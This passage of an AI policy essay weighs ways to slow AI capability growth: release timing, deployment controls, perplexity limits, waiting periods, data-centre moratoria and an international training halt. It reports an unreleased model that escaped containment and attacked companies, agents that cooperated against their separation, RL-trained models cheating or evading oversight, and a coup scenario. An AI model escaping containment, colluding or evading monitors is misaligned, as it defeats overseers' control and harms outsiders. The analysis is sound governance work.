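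The third premise is that delaying a release is itself harmful. If development continues during the delay, a company's private models get further ahead of its public ones. People outside the company have less chance to understand what is coming and react to it. A few people also control the most capable systems, and outsiders can't use them for safety research or to help governments coordinate. In AI 2027, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the sudden acceleration, which is one reason nobody responds effectively. Early access for selected partners would help somewhat, but according to the post, it would probably miss most of the benefits of a public release.

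The post therefore proposes that when a model can almost automate AI research, the company should release it to the public before using it for research, which reverses the usual order. If a model is too dangerous for either step, it may also be too dangerous to train.

The post also acknowledges that an early release helps competitors. They can use the new model to automate their own research, which brings dangerous capabilities sooner and shrinks the leading company's lead. The post suggests that the benefits of release probably outweigh this, but gives no estimate. A company could give competitors less help by blocking the use of its model for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

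The post also concedes that a delayed release might be a political step towards limits on internal use, because a government that can block releases may find it easier to impose those limits. The post expresses the hope that people who support delays for this reason will acknowledge it, at least to themselves.

The argument makes a strong case for where to intervene but a weaker one for the need for early release, because publishing information about a model can reduce some of the harm from secrecy. METR wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities, explain how they decide whether to build more powerful models, and protect whistleblowers. Stix and colleagues propose that companies tell government agencies about a model's abilities and safeguards before using it internally. Outsiders could then prepare for the model while criminals still had no access to it. METR acknowledges that disclosure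 reduces security somewhat, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they have never heard of. Disclosure also does little to reduce the concentration of power, because outsiders still can't use the model.

### How a private lead could concentrate power

A company could gain a large lead without outsiders noticing. Governments can watch for data centre construction and large chip purchases, but Stix and colleagues point out that capability could rise rapidly without either if AI research mainly improves software. The company might then acquire abilities that people associate with states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without answering to voters.

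Someone could use such abilities to seize power. An ordinary coup requires the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or warn others. With sufficiently capable AI, a small group could do without most of them. In a scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may begin with harmless projects and gradually turn to personal aims. The model writes propaganda, finds people's psychological weaknesses and plans operations that would once have required a large staff and left a paper trail. Aligning the model with its users' wishes doesn't prevent this, because the model would then do what the plotters ask.

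Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, has a similar concern about governments. In his Windows on Theory post, he imagines a tax agency staffed by AI systems that would never leak, resign or blow the whistle if told to pursue the government's political opponents. He doesn't think developers can solve this by giving models good character. A model working on classified material may lack the outside information needed to recognise a power grab, and Barak considers it undemocratic for a company to build AI that decides when to leak secrets.

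Barak would rather give strong AI to the people who hold governments to account, including legislators, judges, journalists and ordinary citizens. A rule that reserves the best models for developers and security agencies would prevent this. He therefore wants safety restrictions to address specific, measurable risks, and worries that only a "chosen few" will be able to use the best AI.

Barak also disputes that a model can be too dangerous to release but safe enough for internal use. Training the next model and working on national security are among the most sensitive uses of AI. He argues that a company that can make a model reliable enough for those uses should also be able to make it safe for the public. Failures may also go unnoticed in a closed setting, whereas millions of users would soon find many of them.

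Barak acknowledges the difference between the two groups of users but underestimates it. A hundred trusted engineers won't try to make a virus with the model, while some of a billion users might. A model can therefore be suitable for the engineers but not for the public. His argument still counts against a company that withholds a model as dangerous while letting it work on the company's own systems with little supervision.

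### The case for control at deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor reach almost the opposite conclusion about where to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers create it. Many steps lie between a gain in capability and its effect on society, and people can intervene at each one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry much less about how fast capabilities grow.

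Narayanan and Kapoor's original Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change things in the world. A highly capable model with no access to a bank account, a laboratory or the internet has little power. People can limit that access, monitor what the model does and require human approval for important steps. Narayanan and Kapoor believe these methods can control AI even if its goals are wrong, and that this isn't especially hard. They would rely on the same approach if AI began improving itself, because a model can't gain permission to run a factory by redesigning its own algorithms.

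They also oppose attempts to confine advanced AI to a few organisations, partly because this concentrates power. They agree with Barak and *Beware delaying public deployment* on this, but disagree with them about whether slowing AI development is necessary.

They argue in part that organisations adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, buy new systems and retrain its staff. An AI company faces few of these obstacles when it uses its own model to write its own code. It can start within days, and competition gives it a reason to grant the model wide access. Society therefore has the least time to intervene when a developer uses its own model internally.

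Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near this. By summer 2026, leading developers believed they were close to automating AI research.

### Both views against the incident

Whether the July incident contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor depends on what counts as deployment. If it means public release, they were wrong, because an unreleased model attacked several companies. If it includes any use that gives a model access to real computers, the incident fits their account well. The model's weights did no harm until OpenAI ran the model with tools on systems that turned out to have a route to the internet. On this reading, control at deployment has to begin inside the developer, where delaying a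 release does not help.

OpenAI mostly adopted the kind of remedies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and there is some evidence that these helped. An internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission as early as late May, yet the company failed to prevent the July attack. In September, according to 北京商报, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI's safety case had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, but it was right that monitoring would detect it if it did. But the September incident was less serious than the July attack, so it was an easier test.

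The evidence supports much less strongly the claim that controlling misaligned AI isn't especially hard. OpenAI has expert staff and strong reasons to contain its models, but its containment failed twice in three months. Getting better at finding software flaws also makes a model better at escaping from flawed software. OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Containment therefore has to improve at least as fast as the models do, and a developer whose containment falls behind has a reason to slow capability growth.

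*Beware delaying public deployment* was right that internal use can be dangerous and that outsiders may hear about it late. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs of trouble. Other executives were still pressing for an explanation on 24 July, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The full technical report appeared on 26 August. Some of this delay was reasonable, since a company can't explain an attack before it understands it. But OpenAI also waited until late September to disclose that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer.

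About a week before OpenAI's disclosure, Barak published a fictional account of a disaster in which governments restrict the best AI to developers and security agencies, and the public learns what the AI can do only when it acts in the outside world without permission.

The incident gives less support to the idea that a smaller gap between private and public models would have prevented the harm. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, part of a model family OpenAI released that summer. Releasing the research model as well would have let outsiders study it, but would also have given attackers a capable hacking tool. The more obvious remedy was to test it under better safeguards.

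The incident also doesn't test the post's most important claim, that a misaligned model will pass its goals to its successor. OpenAI has not reported that the research model tried to do this. The company plans to train models not to cheat and to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. This suggests what Barak calls bounded misalignment, where a model pursues its task by unacceptable means but has no secret long-term goal of its own.

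Barak finds bounded misalignment reassuring because one AI system can still monitor another without the two conspiring. That is less certain given the unauthorised cooperation between OpenAI's agents, which started working together even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. However, they were not monitoring each other, so this was not a case of a monitor conspiring with the system it was monitoring.

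The two pauses addressed the source of the danger and barely affected ChatGPT's users. One lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, which gave OpenAI time to repair particular weaknesses in its containment. Finding out whether a model has hidden goals, or would pass them on to its successor, may take much longer.

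## Loss of control: what slower growth in capability buys

Slower capability growth gives researchers more time to find and correct misalignment before models can resist correction. The extra time is most useful when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them but can't yet evade correction.

During the window, researchers can deliberately train models to have a dangerous flaw, such as deceiving their overseers, and then test ways to detect and remove it. These models are called model organisms. A slowdown helps to the extent that it lengthens the window, and the added time may be longer or shorter than the slowdown itself.

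### Time inside the critical window

felipecalerof uses this idea to argue against short pauses. Suppose that the best model scores 95 on a capability index, that the score rises by 10 points a year, and that the critical window runs from 100 to 110.

| | Enters the window | Leaves the window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause at 95, then 10 points a year | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
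| Six-month pause at 95, then 15 points a year | Month 10 | Month 18 | 8 months |
| Half speed from 100 to 110 | Month 6 | Month 30 | 24 months |

If growth resumes at the same rate after the pause, both dates move back by six months and researchers still get only a year in the window. If an overhang builds up during the pause, growth could rebound to 15 points a year. Developers would then reach 110 on the same date as they would have without a pause, and researchers would have lost four of their most useful months. Halving the growth rate inside the window gives researchers an extra year.

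The rebound in this example is larger than the one felipecalerof expects, which would make up only part of the lost ground. A rebound also matters less if the pause comes early. If developers had paused at 85, they would have caught up by the time they reached 100, and researchers would have had the full 12 months.

The comparison also slightly favors slowing down, since half speed delays the dangerous level by a year and the pause lasts only six months. A one-year pause at 109 would give researchers almost two years in the window, most of it with the most informative models. But nobody knows where 110 is, and a developer who aims to stop at 109 may overshoot. felipecalerof prefers slowing down mainly because of this uncertainty, but accepts that a pause could be right if danger arrives abruptly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes longer than slow growth would allow.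 A government could also combine the two by slowing growth on the way into the window, pausing, and then letting capability rise slowly once researchers have learned most of what they can from the current models.

Slowing down helps most near the top of the window. Suppose that a month of alignment work counts for nothing at capability level 100 and as a full month at 110, with its value rising steadily in between. Going at half speed from 100 to 105 delays the dangerous level by six months, as does going at half speed from 105 to 110, but the first adds work worth 1.5 full months and the second adds 4.5.

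### An illustration from METR's measurements

The index above is imaginary, but METR measures something similar, called a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

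A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The time needed to get there is:

doubling time × log₂(167 / 27) = doubling time × 2.63

At the current rate, models would go from 27-hour to 167-hour tasks in about 9.5 months. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would take about 19 months. If those levels happened to mark the start and end of the critical window, the slower growth would give researchers about 9.5 more months.

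The result depends on which data are used. METR's figure for March 2025 was about one hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, and at that rate models would go from 27 hours to 167 in about 11 months. However, the two measurements come from different sets of tasks. There is also no evidence that a model becomes able to escape human control at 167 hours, or at any other time horizon. A model that completes month-long programming tasks half the time may still be poor at deceiving people.

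Trends can also change abruptly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so a forecast that extended the older line would have badly underestimated them.

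In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may have applied large-scale reinforcement learning to reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, the recent acceleration is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and a steady doubling time is a reasonable guess for the next year. If AI assistance is the main cause, the doubling time could keep shrinking, and models would reach month-long tasks sooner.

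### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity. He divides what people need for safe development into three abilities: making new levels of capability safe, judging how risky they are, and holding back when they are too risky. He calls the last ability "capability restraint."

He argues that anyone who opposes restraint must either deny that there are realistic cases where humanity survives only by slowing down, or accept that humanity will not survive in those cases.

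This is a stronger argument for being able to slow down than for slowing down at any particular moment. Carlsmith makes the same distinction, and is most confident about "building the brakes", so that governments can act if the evidence of danger gets stronger. He also thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would already be showing a lot of restraint as it approached transformative AI. His doubts are mostly about whether real governments can carry out that restraint well.

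Governments have one important advantage, which is that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a few suppliers. Algorithms are much harder to control, and as they improve, any computing power outside a limit becomes more useful. Suppose that countries agree to stop training runs above a certain size, and that a hidden cluster has 1% of the computing power needed for a run of that size. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the cluster could train a model that matches the best permitted one after about 4.2 years. With a ninefold cut each year, it would take about 2.1 years.

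An agreement would also have to cover both halting progress, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting", and permitting it to continue, which he calls "green-lighting". A halt requires countries to check only that nobody is going ahead, but approving further progress requires them to judge whether a new system is safe, which may be difficult unless they share algorithms and other secrets. Countries could agree on a halt first and leave approval for later, but if the halt began to fail, they would soon need a way to make that judgment.

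Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power by centralising AI development, or that democracies could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. Badly designed limits could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. These risks depend heavily on how long the restraint lasts, and its supporters disagree widely about that.

### How much time is enough

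Amodei hopes that "an extra year or two" of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field).

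The two sides disagree partly about the goal, since a measure can greatly reduce a risk without making it very small. They also disagree about how hard the problem is, because Amodei goes on to say in the second part of his essay that the right choices can make the risks very small.

To see why this matters so much, suppose researchers have the same chance of solving alignment in each year of the critical window.

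| Chance of success each year | Solved within 1 year | Solved within 3 years | Time needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 3.3 years |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 10.3 years |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 21.9 years |

If researchers would have one year to solve alignment without a slowdown, two more years are very valuable if their chance of success is 50% a year. If it is 10%, they would still be much more likely to fail than succeed, even with the extra time. Nobody knows the true figure. Alignment is also unlikely to be a single problem with a single solution, and the chance of success may rise as AI gets better at research. The evidence doesn't show whether a year or two would be enough or many years are needed.

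It is easier to estimate whether a proposed limit would provide the time its supporters want. Amodei's main proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days between training a much more capable model and using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer over time.

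Lifland estimates how long these waits would delay full automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | AI research automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
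| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The delays are modest because a developer can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. They are still longer than one waiting period because each new model is subject to its own. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

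On these estimates, Amodei's proposed wait would provide much less than the year or two he wants. If the delay to superintelligence kept growing in proportion to the wait, developers would have to hold each model back for almost six months to gain a year. Anthropic also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

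Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is far more scathing. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but the 14-day wait makes him think 85 is closer. Even 14-day waits for six more generations of Claude would total only 84 days.

The comparison is fair about the size of Anthropic's first step but less fair about its purpose. Lifland, who also considers the step too small, thinks practising the method has some value. A company that has never kept its best model from its own researchers may discover problems during a two-week wait that would be much more damaging during a six-month one.

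### Rivals, overhang and lost benefits

If only one developer slows down, it can't gain more time than its lead. Suppose the leader is at 100, at the bottom of the critical window, a rival is at 94, and both improve by 10 points a year. The leader would normally reach 110 in one year and the rival in 1.6 years. If the leader halves its speed, the rival overtakes it after 1.2 years and still reaches 110 after 1.6. The world gains about seven months, and it would gain no more if the leader stopped completely. The rival would then be the first to cross into danger, and it may be less careful than the leader.

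Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He supports export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead over China, and he also supports negotiating with China. Lifland accepts that the lead is far shorter than the many years he wants, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

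Lifland's plan depends on the talks finishing before China catches up. Amodei's depends on alignment being solvable within a lead that is probably short. The length of the lead limits both plans unless they also slow the rival.

An overhang makes a long slowdown harder to enforce. As chips and algorithms improve, more countries and companies can afford to exceed the limit, and each has more to gain from doing so. felipecalerof points out that a gradual slowdown reduces some of this pressure by allowing capability to rise. A slowdown of several years might also reduce demand for chips, so manufacturers would earn less, gain less experience and improve their products more slowly. This could shrink the overhang, and the existing shortage of computing power could limit it further. felipecalerof is not confident about either effect, because both depend on complicated questions about the AI industry's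 economics. An overhang is a better reason to lift a limit gradually than to never impose one.

Developers could also waste the extra time. A longer critical window gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model and competitors more time to copy it, so the slowdown could increase the overall danger if nobody does useful safety work meanwhile. felipecalerof suggests letting a company do more research when regulators approve its evidence that it can manage faster progress, which would give it a commercial reason to use the time well.

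Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for AI that can defend against other AI, for instance by protecting infrastructure from rogue agents. But Pachocki says this can't justify recklessness. A defender has to be aligned, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. The need for defence is therefore a better reason to use current models defensively than to rapidly train models that nobody can yet trust.

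Even if slowing AI makes the future safer, it harms anyone who dies of a disease that faster progress would have cured in time. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Suppose that advanced AI would bring 50 years of equal benefits, that a catastrophe at the start would destroy them all, and that the chance of avoiding one is 90%. Going ahead now gives an expected 0.9 × 50 = 45 years of benefits. After a one-year delay, 49 years remain, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe above 45/49, or about 92%. A year of successful alignment work could easily add those two percentage points, but a year in which developers do nothing useful or a rival catches up is unlikely to.

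### Limiting how well a model predicts text

A government or a group of developers that wants to slow capability growth needs a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, where the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and that later training mainly puts that intelligence to use.

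To measure perplexity, a developer shows the pretrained model some text that was absent from its training data. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Researchers also call this number the loss. A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would score 0.92, and at 50% it would score 0.69.

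overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This is a safety gate on capability itself, whether or not the developer plans a release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman also want developers to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

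OpenAI's data suggest that such a limit could make a large difference. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the scores of 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the recent rate and 2.7 years at the earlier one. If the critical window lies in that range, a return to the earlier rate would give researchers more than two extra years.

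The acceleration may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured its models on a small amount of text from its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better basis for limits than computing power, because it reflects more efficient algorithms as well as larger training runs. Limits based on perplexity would therefore help with the algorithmic progress that worries Carlsmith.

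Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't measure improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

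To support his point about reinforcement learning, Kaplan compares loss with AECI, an index of overall capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Pretraining still matters, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models became far more useful.

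Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. A limit would therefore slow progress to about 52% of its previous rate, with a plausible range of 35–75%.

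A one-year critical window would then last about 1.9 years, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years across Ivanov's range. That is close to both the earlier example of halved growth and the lower end of what Amodei wants. But the estimate is based on developers who were free to improve pretraining. If a limit prevented that, they would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, and progress could be faster than 52% of the unrestricted rate. Ivanov also isn't sure that results for open-weight models apply to the leading private ones.

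Manipulation may be a worse problem. Ivanov points out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Inspectors would easily catch that trick, but a developer might find subtler ones. Even without cheating, comparing different companies' models is difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Kaplan says outsiders can compare only the slopes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves.

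Kaplan's objections count strongly against a limit based on loss alone, but much less against Pachocki's proposal, which allows for other measurements. Kaplan wants developers to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger than loss is, but none gives a single number as simple, and developers would still have to agree where to set the limits.

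### Whether slower growth makes models better aligned

Slower capability growth mainly gives people time to work on misalignment and limits the harm it can do in the meantime. It doesn't by itself improve a model's aims. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei feared agents with similar misalignment and greater capability. If capability had stopped growing that summer, future agents could have done less damage, but they would still have had the flaw that led to the attack.

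How much slower growth helps therefore depends on how much safety work is done in the extra time. Suppose a safety team removes half of a model's remaining dangerous flaws each year. If the critical window lasts one year, half the flaws are left at the end. If the developer halves its speed and keeps the team working at the same rate, the window lasts two years and a quarter are left. If it also halves the team's rate of work, half are left, the same as without the slowdown.

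Slower growth can improve alignment indirectly by reducing haste. A developer under less pressure can discard a bad training run and start again, as OpenAI did after the September incident, instead of patching the result. It can also take longer to check a model before letting it help build the next one, which makes misalignment less likely to pass from one generation to the next. But a limit on perplexity might slow capability growth and still make each new model less well aligned, if developers responded by relying more on reinforcement learning. That kind of training rewards results, so a model may learn to get them by cheating or evading oversight.

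## Limits that act on several risks at once

One argument for slowing capability growth is that it helps with any AI risk, since nobody can misuse a model that doesn't exist or use it to replace staff. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists carbon emissions, job losses, inequality and cyberattacks among the harms that a capability slowdown might reduce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, apply the same reasoning to a complete halt. They mainly want to prevent an AI takeover, but they expect a halt to help with misuse and mass unemployment too, so people who aren't worried about misalignment could also support it.

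The argument has the order of events right but leaves out the time between them. Suppose capability grows by one point a month and every developer halves its speed today. The public gets each model two months after the developer does, open-weight developers match it after eight months, and a typical employer has built it into its work after 14. The table shows how many points weaker the slowdown would make each group's AI.

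| | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model inside a developer | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Best public model | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Best open-weight model | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Model in use at a typical employer | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A year into the slowdown, the developer's own researchers are working with much weaker models than they would have had, but the typical employer has noticed no difference. Firms that had no AI are still adopting the models already on sale. Ordinary criminals are also barely affected, because last year's model already writes good phishing emails. The slowdown does more against attacks that need a capability no model yet has, such as the ability to help design a new virus.

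*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that while pacing remains undefined, its supporters will claim benefits it wouldn't bring. A likely example is the claim that a cap on research would protect next year's jobs.

### How less deployment can slow research

Limits on deployment can also slow research, because developers fund research partly with money from customers and partly with money from investors, who want to see that customers are paying. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase in computing power all at once, and would more likely fund tenfold increases and check the returns after each one. A heavy tax on inference or a long delay to releases would make those returns look worse.

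Suppose a developer spends $60 billion a year on research, with $20 billion coming from customers and $40 billion from investors. A limit on deployment cuts the money from customers by 30%, to $14 billion. If investors keep providing $40 billion, research spending falls by 10%. If they also cut their funding by 30%, research spending falls by 30%.

In the short run, though, the same limit could speed up research, because chips that aren't serving customers can run experiments. The company in Larsen and Dean's illustration uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. If a government stopped it from serving customers at all, it could use 30% more computing power for that research until the money ran out.

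Limiting deployment is an unreliable way to slow capability growth. It works slowly, by reducing developers' revenue, and hardly works at all if investors are betting on much more powerful AI in future and don't mind poor sales today. Narrow limits, like a ban on chatbots in primary schools, would barely affect revenue.

### Moratoria on new data centres

Limiting total computing power affects both research and customers. The main U.S. proposal of this kind is Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction and upgrading of sites that develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need.

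The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that require the government to approve AI products before release, prevent job displacement and share the wealth that AI companies generate. The laws would also have to stop new data centres from raising household electricity bills, harming the environment or going ahead without local consent. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

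The bill's sponsors give reasons that cover most of the risks in this debate. Its findings cite Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and the Oracle founder Larry Ellison's expectation of constant AI surveillance. At a press conference on 17 November 2026, supporters in the House talked more about local harms. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026) quotes Chellie Pingree of Maine, who said data centres were straining the grid, polluting air and water, and driving up costs.

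When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the House version, introduced on 24 June, as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. In July, Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026) reported that Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, was threatening a national moratorium if his party won the House and AI still lacked guardrails.

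The Democrats won both chambers in November, so the bill's prospects have improved. But Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed. The Trump administration wants more data centres, so Trump could veto the bill even if Congress passes it.

A moratorium would leave existing data centres running, so a company with 100 units of computing power that had planned to have 200 a year from now would still have 100. If it kept the split in Larsen and Dean's illustration, research would get 64 units instead of 128, and customers would get 19 instead of 38. Even if the company cut off every customer, research would get only 83 units.

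An AI company under a moratorium would probably raise its prices, which would slow job loss by making AI more expensive to use. A moratorium would therefore affect jobs sooner than a cap on research would. Hospitals and the volunteers trying to patch open-source software would also have to pay more for AI.

Fist and Khan's report for the Institute for Progress (IFP) criticises the moratorium because, besides slowing AI research, it would stop anyone from using new computing power to solve other problems. Alignment experiments and the monitoring of AI agents both need a lot of computing power, so a moratorium could slow the work it is meant to allow time for.

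The conditions for ending the moratorium are also a problem. If researchers solved alignment tomorrow, construction would still have to wait for laws on electricity bills and union wages. The safety review in the bill happens before a product's release, so Congress could meet that condition without controlling what developers do with their models internally. Construction would then resume while the danger from internal use remained.

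### An international halt to larger models

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP, when training an existing model further | Prohibited |
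| More than 10²² FLOP, but below the limits above | Requires approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The agreement's upper limit is low, at a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model.

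To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and put every large cluster in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The largest cluster allowed elsewhere would have the power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025 and can together perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, and in practice perhaps four. A run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week.

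The agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, because a limit on chips alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit after about 15 months. A single invention can also produce roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers as well as inspections.

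A limit on training can also miss progress that comes from inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* argues that the assumptions behind such limits may be breaking down as developers get better results by using more computing power when a model answers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They think their proposed agreement would probably have been sufficient if governments had adopted it soon after it was written, but warn that delay could weaken it.

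The agreement deliberately lets people keep using existing AI. That preserves most of the benefits of current models, but it also lets employers keep installing them and criminals keep using the ones whose weights are public. The moratorium and the agreement therefore reach different risks:

| | Data-centre moratorium | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
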